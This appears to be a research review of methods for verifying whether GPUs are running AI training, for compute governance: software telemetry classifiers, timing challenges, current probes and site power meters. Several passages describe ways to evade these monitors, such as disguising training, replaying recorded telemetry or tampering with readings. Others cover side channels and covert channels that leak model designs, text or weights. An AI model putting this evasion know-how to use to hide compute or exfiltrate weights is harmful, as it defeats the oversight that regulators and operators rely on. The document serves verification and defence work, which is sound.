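Training differs from inference partly in how much energy it uses. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation and energy as reading it during inference, because training includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari consider this the hardest difference to hide. They also cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training.

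Energy use alone cannot distinguish training from inference, though. The factor of three is per token, and a power reading does not include the number of tokens. A GPU that processes three times as many tokens during inference could use as much energy as one that is training.

Memory use also helps identify training. Training has to store gradients and optimizer data as well as the model itself, so memory use tends to climb at the start and then stay level. The classifier therefore uses the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time it takes to level off, along with the relation between memory use and power.

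Training is also repetitive. Suppose a GPU's power dips every ten seconds, when the chips finish a step and exchange results. If an analyst shifts a copy of the power trace by ten seconds and lays it over the original, the dips line up and the two traces correlate strongly. If the shift is five seconds, the dips fall between those in the original and the correlation is weak. The classifier uses these correlations for shifts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 readings, along with a more general search for cycles in power. Because it gets only one reading a second, it cannot properly follow a cycle shorter than two seconds.

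Inference often leaves a less regular trace, with idle periods between requests and sudden changes in load, and the classifier includes measures of both.

These changes over time matter because a single snapshot often does not distinguish training from other workloads. A common measure of a program is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio for 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. Reading a long prompt, for example, uses the same kind of large matrix multiplication as a forward pass in training, so the ratio is nearly identical. Generating an answer token by token is easier to distinguish from training because it needs far more data per operation.

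For practical use, the researchers split the decision into two steps. The first classifier uses every feature to decide whether the job is AI, because a large memory footprint and sustained high power are good signs of AI. If it is, a second classifier decides whether the job is training or inference. This classifier leaves out the average levels of power, memory and clock speed and relies on the shape and rhythm of the trace, which carry over better from one model or chip to another.

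Of the nine readings, PCIe traffic is the most relevant to neighbours, because it measures directly what a neighbour has to infer from delays. The published accuracy is for all nine readings combined, so it does not show how well PCIe traffic would do alone. The researchers say the hardest features to fake are total energy, the relation between power and memory, and the levelling-off of memory. A neighbour on another GPU, timing its own transfers over the host link, could not measure any of these.

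### New chips and larger runs

A classifier trained on only one type of GPU did not always work on another. When it was trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. A classifier trained on a consumer card was often right less than half the time on a data-centre GPU, which is worse than a coin toss. Differences in scale probably explain part of this, since 6 GB fills the laptop chip's memory but only 3% of the B200's.

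Training the classifier on varied data largely solved the problem. The researchers held out each of the nine GPU models in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. It labelled ordinary workloads with at least 99% accuracy on every GPU model and made no mistakes on eight of them. The website classifiers in *LockedDown* did far worse when the setup changed, but they had to choose among about 100 sites, while this one only had to separate training from everything else. Many of the same workloads had probably also run on the other eight GPUs, so the test is better evidence that the classifier works on a new chip than that it works on a new chip and a new AI model at once.

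The perfect scores are hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Only training runs were disguised, so those false positives must come from ordinary inference and non-AI work. One possible explanation is that the classifier with the 3.06% rate was also trained on disguised training runs, which may have made it more likely to mistake inference for training. The paper presents the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but it is based on 1,396 runs, which is too many unless the disguised ones are included.

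The experiments were also small compared with a frontier run. They used at most eight GPUs, all in one server, and runs lasted less than three minutes on average. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs easier to recognise than training on one, which they attribute to regular data exchange over NVLink. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its indirect effects, such as changes in power. Rahman and Tajdari expect the communication between servers in larger runs to be distinctive too, but have not tested this.

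The dataset lacks two common kinds of work. One is inference for many users at once, which the researchers list among the gaps. A busy chatbot service may keep its GPUs almost evenly loaded, without the idle periods that reveal a single user's requests. The other is reinforcement learning, which is not among the training categories. Part of reinforcement learning is inference, so a 30-second window might contain only inference. A monitor would then have to observe the job for longer.

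Even so, an operator can judge the size of a run much better than a neighbour can. A cloud provider's billing records might show that a customer used, say, 16,000 H100s for 69 days. At full theoretical speed, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, nearly ten times the EU threshold. The records alone do not show how much of this was training. If telemetry indicated that only a twentieth of the chip-hours went to training, the training run would have used at most 4.8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold.

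A developer might split a training run across several providers so that each sees too little to report. Rahman and Tajdari write that Seferis and Fist have argued that providers could detect this, but the argument assumes each provider can recognise training on its own servers.

### More detail at a higher price

A GPU can provide much more detailed information than nine readings a second. Its performance counters record how many operations of each type each small program performs and how much data it moves. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used these counters to check claims about a model's size during inference.

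The method works because a larger model needs larger matrix multiplications, and more of them. The number of operations depends on the width and number of the model's layers. A program can use the counter readings to work out whether a model below or above a given size could have produced them. A customer could use this to check that a provider is running the large model they paid for, and a regulator could check that a model does not exceed a permitted size. The group's code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on three types of GPU, using claimed model sizes 25% below and above the true ones.

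Collecting counters this detailed slows the job being measured. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, the tool that reads the counters, is meant for programmers finding out why their code is slow, not for continuous monitoring. A provider could check short samples, but would then know little about what the chip did the rest of the time.

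Rahman and Tajdari also report that Xu and colleagues' method identified types of inference with 87–93% accuracy. That figure is not directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own 98.2%, because the tasks differ. Xu and colleagues' method has not been shown to separate inference from training. A verifier could use easily collected telemetry to tell whether a chip is training, and detailed counters to tell how big a model it is running.

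### Timing a GPU's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that a verifier may not be able to trust any reading from the GPU or its server. The verifier therefore gives the GPU a task and measures how long it takes to return the answer. If the GPU is also doing other work, the task competes for its processors or memory and takes longer.

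This is the closest governance research has come to the neighbour's method. Unlike the neighbour, the verifier has the operator's permission and runs its task on the same GPU as the job it is meant to detect, so even work that never crosses the host link can delay that task.

In each round, the verifier sends a problem containing a new random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks that the answer is correct and records how long the operator took to return it. After many rounds, it compares the average time with a limit. If the limit is two seconds and the average is three, then probably either the GPU was doing other work or a slower device was answering.

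Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of task, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the GPU:

| Task | What it competes for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a number that satisfies a random condition | General processors and memory | Needs many answers and a lot of power |
| Multiplying large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most of the work in AI | Needs many answers and a lot of power |
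| A long calculation whose steps must run in order | General processors | Takes up processing time continuously |
| Reading a large block of stored data | The GPU's own memory | Takes up most of that memory |

The search task needs many answers because its solving times vary widely by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single slow answer is weak evidence of a slowdown. The average of n answers has a typical error of 1/√n of the mean, which is 10% for 100 answers and about 6% for 300. The verifier therefore needs about 100 answers to detect a 20% slowdown clearly. The step-by-step calculation takes nearly the same time on every attempt, so it needs fewer answers.

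The researchers ran language models on the same GPU to test whether other work delayed the answers. On a T4, an older data-centre chip, a model using 2 GB of memory delayed the search task somewhat, and one using 9 GB delayed it more. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix task more. The matrix task competes mostly for tensor cores and the step-by-step calculation competes mostly for general processors, so comparing their delays could show which part of the chip was busy. Heavy use of the tensor cores would suggest that the other work was AI.

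The memory task gave the clearest signal. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and, at unpredictable moments, set a task that required reading it. If the data had moved to the server's main memory, PCIe transfers delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed more memory than the stored data left free, so part of the data moved and the delay was clear.

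These measurements show that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training. Every competing job in the tests was language-model inference, and similar delays might come from training, simulation or rendering. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as heuristic indicators. They did not set formal limits for different kinds of hardware or measure how often their method would raise false alarms or miss a busy GPU. A late answer would be reason enough to investigate if an agreement required certain chips to stand idle, but it would mean very little if the agreement allowed inference and restricted only training.

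The overhead would be a problem on working hardware. The three tasks that use the processors ran continuously, and each raised power consumption, took up memory and slowed the legitimate model. The memory task ran only occasionally, so it had almost no effect on power or speed. But it took up 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80 GB H100, and few companies would give that up on every chip in a data centre.

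The method also requires some trust in the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such tasks run on the operator's own hardware. Monfared and colleagues can use tiny rounding differences to detect which model of GPU produced an answer, but not which individual GPU. A quick answer therefore does not prove that the chip under inspection was free.

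### Why the readings need protection

The 98.2% accuracy assumes that the readings are genuine, and on ordinary hardware they seem to be. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that a desktop GPU reported with measurements from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, above a baseline of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer.

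The weak point is the route from the sensor to the verifier. A reading passes through the chip's firmware, the driver, the management library, a monitoring program and a network. A company that runs its own data centre controls most of this route. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) says such a company could report made-up values, or replay a recording of a permitted job while running a hidden one.

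A better classifier would not solve this problem, because it receives only a list of numbers, and a recording of real inference has all the features of real inference. The classifier would correctly label the recording as inference, but the verifier would still be wrong about what the chip was doing.

The danger depends on who is hiding the training. If a customer rents virtual machines, the cloud provider can collect telemetry through software the customer does not control, and the customer would have to break into the provider's systems to forge it. Ansari therefore rates workload classification as deployable now where the provider cooperates. On a bare-metal server, the customer may also control the operating system, so the provider would need another way to take the readings. Where the developer owns the data centre, as Meta does at its Prometheus site, there is no independent provider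 to rely on.

For such cases, Rahman and Tajdari list three protections. First, the monitor must read the sensors through a path that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area of the chip's firmware. Second, the chip must sign each reading with a secret key built into the hardware. If each signed message includes a new random number from the verifier, an old recording will fail the check because it contains the wrong number. Third, the computer that runs the monitor must prove at start-up that it is running the approved software, because otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

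Each protection covers a different part of the route, so leaving one out would undermine the others. For example, a signature proves that the message came from the chip and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the reading can still be false if the operator is able to alter the value before the chip signs it.

Kimpson and colleagues state that the protected paths and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no sealed record of its own activity, and that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. They also doubt that existing security features could make up for this. Researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode at low cost, and NVIDIA does not claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks.

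Building the protections would take years. Ansari says today's performance counters exist for debugging and were not designed to resist tampering. Counters that securely record how many operations a chip performs are a more ambitious goal than signed telemetry. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, a verifier that does not trust the operator needs a measurement that bypasses the operator's software, such as one from its own probe on the power supply.

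## Recognising training from electrical power

Every operation on a chip takes energy, so a verifier with its own instrument can learn something about a chip's work by measuring the electricity the chip draws. To test this idea, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current going into a single GPU, while Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole site.

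### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. When the current in the cables changes, the magnetic field around them changes too, and the coil detects this. It does not respond to a steady current, so it measured fluctuations in the GPU's power demand but not its overall power use.

The researchers recorded the power use of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and during three kinds of training: updating every parameter, updating only a small set of added parameters, and combining the gradients from several batches before each update. They took ten five-second traces of each model under each of these four conditions, giving 510 traces of training and 170 of inference. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms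 and an idle GPU.

The classifier used 30 features of each trace, most of which describe how the signal divides between fast and slow fluctuations. Like the telemetry classifier, it first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, was 0.955.

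A dip in the GPU's current during the optimizer update distinguishes training from inference, which has no update. In the forward and backward passes, the GPU multiplies large matrices, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and its current high. In the update, it does little arithmetic on each parameter, but it has to read the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's stored data from memory and write the new values back. The arithmetic units spend much of this time waiting, so the current drops. An H200 can move about 4.8 TB a second to and from its memory, so an update that moves 100 GB takes at least 20 milliseconds.

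An instrument doesn't have to be very fast to detect a 20-millisecond dip. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%. At two bytes per reading, probes on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would produce 320 GB of data every second at the full rate, but about 1.2 GB at the lower one.

The probe also avoids forged telemetry because it belongs to the verifier and measures the current directly. Unless the operator tampers with the probe, they can change the reading only by changing what the GPU does. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference, detection fell to 48–88% in the hardest case, but adding a check for the optimizer update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

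The verifier needs physical access, because someone has to fit the probe, protect it from tampering and probably monitor it on site. Each probe in this design covers one GPU, so a verifier would need thousands for a frontier run or have to inspect a sample of the GPUs. Researchers have also used physical measurements to recover a model's architecture, so a developer may object to a probe that collects this much detail.

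The experiment was narrow. All the traces came from one GPU running a single workload in a continuous loop, and none of the models was large enough to need several GPUs. The inference traces covered only the reading of prompts, which is hard to distinguish from training because it is so similar to a forward pass in training. They left out the generation of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time.

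A later test suggests that the classifier may not work well on other people's workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two versions of it to new recordings from the same type of GPU. One version, which had learned from both disguised and ordinary training, labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Kimpson used a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters, and a different sampling rate, so it is unclear which change caused the errors. But a verifier could face similar differences at any new site.

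### Comparing a chip with its declared work

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a GPU will run, the verifier records the electrical current while it runs those workloads, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current doesn't match the recordings. This works without a description of what training looks like, but an alarm indicates only that the GPU is running something undeclared, which may not be training.

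The monitor used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random and treats a recording as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate from the others. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of this work, so that about 5% of them would exceed it. To avoid reacting to brief anomalies, the monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five successive windows looked unusual.

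On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour.

The method depends heavily on the initial recordings. When Kimpson left out the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which any verifier would notice. A subtler mistake was to use idle recordings to set the threshold but omit them from the examples of normal work. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and there were no false alarms to reveal the problem. A verifier could catch this particular mistake by running known training and checking that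 the monitor reacts. The verifier would also have to supervise the recordings, because an operator could corrupt them deliberately.

Even honest recordings went out of date quickly. In a rough check, a monitor given examples from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved this, but Kimpson's operator ran only one small model. A cloud company that serves hundreds of models, or lets customers run whatever they like, would struggle to declare and record everything in advance.

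### The training cycle at a whole site

A meter on a site's main supply can detect the rhythm that thousands of GPUs produce together, but it is too far away to pick out the faster optimizer update on one GPU. In synchronous training, no GPU starts the next step until all of them have exchanged gradients, so power is high across the site while they compute and lower while they communicate. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The GPUs compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while they communicate.

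That drop may be on the low side. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing data-centre power, reports that large training clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a step, and that this can happen every few seconds.

The cycle becomes easier to detect as more GPUs take part. If 10,000 GPUs all draw 200 watts less at once, the site's demand drops by 2 MW. If they instead fluctuate by 200 watts at unrelated times, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically varies by only √10,000 × 200 watts, or 20 kW. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single A100, which had no other GPUs to wait for, by only about 0.4%.

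Inference at a busy service has no such shared rhythm. GPU measurements in the review by Mughees and colleagues show repeated drops in power during training and irregular bursts during inference.

### Following a cycle that drifts

The simplest way to find a cycle is to calculate how strongly the power varies at each frequency and look for a peak. A training run with one step per second would produce a peak at 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second.

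In a real run, the peak shifts in frequency because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole cluster for seconds to hours. Over several minutes, these shifts spread the cycle's power over a range of frequencies and flatten the peak. In the simulation, the better of two standard tests for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle, but only 59% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz.

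Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method for following a moving signal, which other researchers use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. In each frame, it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out from the typical level. It then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

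score = (total prominence along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

Suppose the training peak has a prominence of 3 in each of the 36 frames and moves by one frequency step ten times. A path that follows it scores (36 × 3 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 2.7. If the peak spends only nine frames at its original frequency, a path that stays there scores about 0.75, assuming it picks up nothing in the other frames. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, so only the moving path would trigger the alarm. Without the penalty for moving, a path could jump between random noise peaks and build up a high score from inference.

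The simulated site ran one large job, which took up 90% of the AI work's peak power, alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The tracker had to classify the large job as training or inference. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected every training run when the drift was up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. Each detection rate came from 200 training traces and 200 inference traces. A 1% false-alarm rate means that two of the 200 inference traces were misclassified as training, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

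A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. The researchers also tested a rule that adds up the evidence from successive windows before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the rule still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small-scale test, the disguise also almost doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

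The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Longer averaging can erase the cycle. If a step takes exactly one second, every one-second average covers one full cycle of high and low power, so all the readings are the same. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%.

Some existing equipment falls short of this. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that the power supplies in Meta's racks report one-second averages, which Meta's monitoring system logs only every few seconds. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter, and would want to anyway if it did not trust the operator.

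### From the simulation to real sites

The detection rates depend on how realistic the simulated power is. The training simulation uses a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) developed in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how AI affects the grid. They took its settings from published measurements but could not test it in detail, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation and did not check it against measured traces. This is the bigger weakness, because a real service with a more regular rhythm than the simulated one would cause more false alarms.

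There is some field evidence for the training cycle. Engineers at the utility Dominion Energy and a colleague at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute measured a 100 MW AI training load from the grid side, taking 30 readings a second (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, 2026). They report that the load's main cycle was slower than 1 Hz. For part of the summer of 2025, the current had components at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, which then disappeared. The pattern could change completely every few days, which they attribute to changes in how the operator ran its training.

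These measurements confirm that a training cycle can still be measured after passing through a site's electrical equipment. They do not test whether training could be detected, because the engineers already knew what the site was used for and did not compare it with sites running inference. Without that knowledge, the cycle was easy to misread. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review by Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), says that a 0.40 Hz cycle in Dominion's records, probably from the same load, at first looked like a grid stability problem.

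Other equipment can produce regular cycles too. Dominion traced an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz to one data-centre campus, whose owner confirmed that it came from the backup power supplies. That oscillation was much too fast for the tracker to misclassify as training, but some other cycles are slow enough. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power management produced fluctuations of 0.31–0.45 Hz when the load varied. Those fluctuations should partly cancel out across many independent GPUs, but a single controller for a whole site could still produce a cycle that resembles training.

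The researchers also simulated five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including a power controller, a repeating non-AI calculation and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers, each using more information than the tracker's score, labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. An alarm from the meter would therefore show that something at the site had a training-like rhythm, and an inspector would still have to find out what it was.

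Some training would not produce the rhythm that the tracker looks for. The tracker covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and steps in a frontier run may take longer. Training Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 69 days, the time estimated earlier, would require processing about 2.6 million tokens a second. At that rate, a step of 16 million tokens would take about six seconds. The verifier could search for slower cycles by analysing longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Similarly, a five-second trace from the current probe could fall entirely between two updates. Reinforcement learning, which is partly inference, may also lack a steady cycle.

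Finally, the site may smooth out the cycle for reasons other than hiding training. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing to protect the grid completely removed the training pulses from one of Meta's clusters. Grid companies have begun to require smoother loads. Southern Company, an American utility, limits fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. This frequency range includes all the frequencies that the tracker searches. A 100 MW training load that dropped by 30% at every step would probably exceed the limit. The rule wouldn't necessarily make training undetectable, since a 10 MW cycle would still be a tenth of that site's power. If batteries do the smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips.

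### Estimating the amount of computation

Even if a verifier knows that a site is training a model, a power meter gives only a rough idea of how much computation the training involves, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 GPU used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and also on the numbers being multiplied.

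Knowing the number format of the declared work narrows the range, but not by enough. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's full capacity for the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, and in a test they hid 41%.

The verifier could lower the limit to 5.9%, but it would have to repeat the declared work on its own hardware, know the operating conditions of the original GPU and make assumptions about what kind of work the operator might hide. There is not yet a reliable way to check those operating conditions.

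Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. 100,000 A100s running at their published peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second each could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the same percentage applied to the whole site, which the researchers do not claim, the hidden work could reach 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold.

### Power and a neighbour's timing trace

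| | Neighbour's timing trace | Probe on a GPU's supply cables | Meter on a site's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Delays on shared hardware | Rapid changes in one GPU's current | Total power, at least twice a second |
| Access | Rented space on the same server | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the power supply |
| Scale | One server | One GPU | All the servers behind the meter |
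| Trust | Operator controls the shared server and who uses it | Verifier owns the probe and must protect it | Verifier owns the meter and must protect it |
| Evidence on training | Small models in the laboratory and on Google Cloud | Real measurements, 97% accuracy across three classes | Simulation, at least 96% detection |

The most important difference between the methods is that a power measurement is more closely related to the computation itself. Training can keep an accelerator busy with little traffic for a neighbour on the host link to detect, but it always uses electricity. The accuracy figures reflect this difference only partly, because the tests used different workloads and involved different classification tasks. The closest neighbour experiment, *NVBleed*, had to identify 18 specific applications, whereas the current probe only had to separate three broad classes.

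A neighbour needs no permission to enter the building, but it must share a server with the developer, and frontier developers normally have their servers to themselves. A current probe or site meter works just as well when the developer is the only customer.

The site meter is also the only one of the three whose signal grows with the size of the run. The GB200 GPUs that Ardestani and colleagues describe draw at most 1,200 watts each, so a 30 MW swing caused by training on them would take at least about 25,000 working in step. The number would be higher if the swing had been smoothed or if each GPU's power fell by less than the full 1,200 watts. The size of the swing doesn't show how long the run has lasted, so the verifier would have to keep measuring to judge whether the run had passed a compute threshold.

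The methods also differ in how much they depend on the operator. A neighbour times its own transfers, so it does not rely on readings that the operator could falsify. But the operator decides which customers share a server and can move the neighbour at any time. If the operator is the company under suspicion, it can keep the neighbour off any server used for the training run.

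## What developers could lose, and what protects them

In experiments, neighbours have learned far more about inference than about training. The table lists what they learned, with the best-supported findings first.

| What the observer learned | Best evidence | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| That a neighbour is active | Video conversions, detected from another virtual machine on Amazon's cloud | Enough traffic on the shared hardware |
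| Which known model is running | F1 of 94.28% for 20 language models on a partitioned H100 | Reference traces of every candidate |
| How long an answer is | Correlation of 0.99 with lengths fixed in advance, 0.71–0.80 otherwise | Pauses between requests |
| Whether the model refused | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 for the smallest model | Refusals much shorter than answers |

A competitor could make some commercial use of the first two. It could get a rough idea of demand for a product from how busy the servers are. If a start-up claims to have built its own model but is running a public one, a neighbour on the same server could discover this by comparing its activity with a reference trace of the public model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes another attack, GhostAccess, which recognised AI workloads across tenants with over 99% accuracy. But an outsider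 has no reference trace of a frontier developer's unreleased model. Answer lengths and refusals mostly expose information about the model's users rather than its developer.

The model's weights are the most valuable thing on the server, and none of these timing measurements revealed them. A malicious program inside the developer's job could send data out through a covert channel. Song and colleagues built one that carried 20 bits per second almost without errors, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years. Covert channels between users who share more hardware are faster, but they also need a malicious program inside the job.

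None of the experiments measured a frontier training run, so they do not show that a neighbour could learn its dataset, total compute or training recipe. All three would probably be difficult to learn. A delay on the host link depends on how much data moves, so equal-sized batches of computer code and poetry would look the same. Total compute depends on how many other servers are working on the model. Two runs whose recipes differ only in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) perform the same operations in the same order, so their traffic should be nearly identical. But other choices in the recipe, such as the number of examples in each batch, would affect the timing.

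A finished model may reveal more about its training data than any neighbour on the same server could learn. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points to a large literature on extracting training examples from models and testing whether a particular example was in the training data.

### What a verifier's instruments could reveal

A verifier's probe can get much closer to the chip than a neighbour can, and researchers have used similar measurements to copy a model's design. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia (2021) recovered a network's layers and their settings by placing a $3 magnetic sensor by a GPU's power cable while the network answered a single query. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training picks up the same kind of signal.

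In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered model designs from up to six metres away. Parts of a GPU give off radio waves, and reading or writing memory changes their strength. Each kind of layer uses memory differently, so the signal shows the order of the layers. On five consumer GPUs, the method identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. In a separate test on one of these GPUs, layer accuracy was 86.7% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference.

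The method also worked on designs that were not in its training data, as long as that data included the same types of layer. Tan and colleagues could not do this from behind a PCIe switch. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image-recognition networks from their emissions and trained the copies, which were about as accurate as the originals.

These experiments involved inference on one GPU at a time. A frontier model runs on many GPUs, whose emissions would mix at a distance. Xiao and colleagues left that problem to future work. A verifier's probe would largely avoid the problem because the probe is attached to a single GPU's cables.

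The probe collects much more data than the verifier needs. The verifier only needs to know whether a GPU is training, but each five-second trace in Gargiulo and Kulp's main dataset contains about 50 million readings. Their classifier worked nearly as well with one reading in 256. Kimpson likewise found that 99.3% of the variation in a training trace was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles per second.

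Taking fewer readings may not protect the design, though. Consider a model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers that reads 8,000 tokens on one GPU. If the model needs two operations per parameter per token and the GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, each layer takes about 14 milliseconds. Even at the lower rate of about 38,000 readings a second, the probe would take more than 500 readings during each layer.

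It might be safer to process the trace inside a sealed probe, send out only the result and delete the rest. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs 30 numbers from each trace, and Kimpson's monitor needs 25 from each five-second window. It is an open question whether those few numbers could still identify a model. The developer would also have to trust that the probe deleted everything else.

Kimpson's method adds its own risk because the verifier has to keep recordings of the developer's declared work. If stolen, these recordings could give an outsider the reference traces it otherwise lacks. Kimpson compares them to the templates that inspectors use to check nuclear warheads. Those inspectors face a similar problem, since a measurement good enough to confirm that a warhead is genuine can also reveal its design.

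Software telemetry can reveal a model's hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers) even when the readings don't contain them. *Energon* (2025) used GPU power and temperature to identify a transformer's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and to classify hyperparameters such as the numbers of layers and attention heads with 100% accuracy. Power and temperature are among the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari call privacy-preserving, partly because the readings contain no hyperparameters. *Energon* tested models that were already trained, and choosing among known options is easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar design. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that physical readings are harmless to share.

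Some measurements could reveal text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the choice of experts alone. Adding noise made this harder but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp already had the expert choices, which an outside observer would first have to obtain. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, an attack called MoEcho used side channels on processors and GPUs to get information about experts, then reconstructed generated text from it. A verifier's log of expert choices would therefore need as much protection as the text.

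A power meter for a whole site reveals much less about a model's design, but it could still show when a large run starts, pauses and ends, which a competitor would like to know.

### Keeping tenants apart

Developers and cloud providers have several possible defences against neighbours, but researchers have tested few of them. Song and colleagues measured two, while Fang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues proposed others without testing them.

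| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the whole server | None reported | Paying for every accelerator in it |
| Scattering tenants over many servers | None reported | Unknown |
| Separate memory controllers | Added delay of 0.3 nanoseconds instead of 336 | Fewer possible placements, unknown effect on speed |
| Evening out memory access | Observer's balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47 | 256 MB of memory in constant use, unknown effect on speed |
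| Random delay | None reported | Slower transfers |

Renting the whole server needs the least testing, because no other customer can run programs on it. Fang and colleagues say it completely eliminates the threat from sharing an FPGA with unknown users, although customers may still share network switches and storage outside the server. A frontier developer normally rents whole servers anyway, so it pays nothing extra for this protection, but a customer who needs only one of a server's eight GPUs might have to pay for all eight.

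Fang and colleagues also suggest that providers scatter customers' jobs, which makes it harder for an observer to share a server with a chosen target. This helps small customers more than large ones. Suppose a provider has 1,000 shared servers and places every rental at random. A competitor who makes ten rentals has about a 1% chance of sharing a server with a job that uses only one. If the job uses 100 servers, the chance is about 65%.

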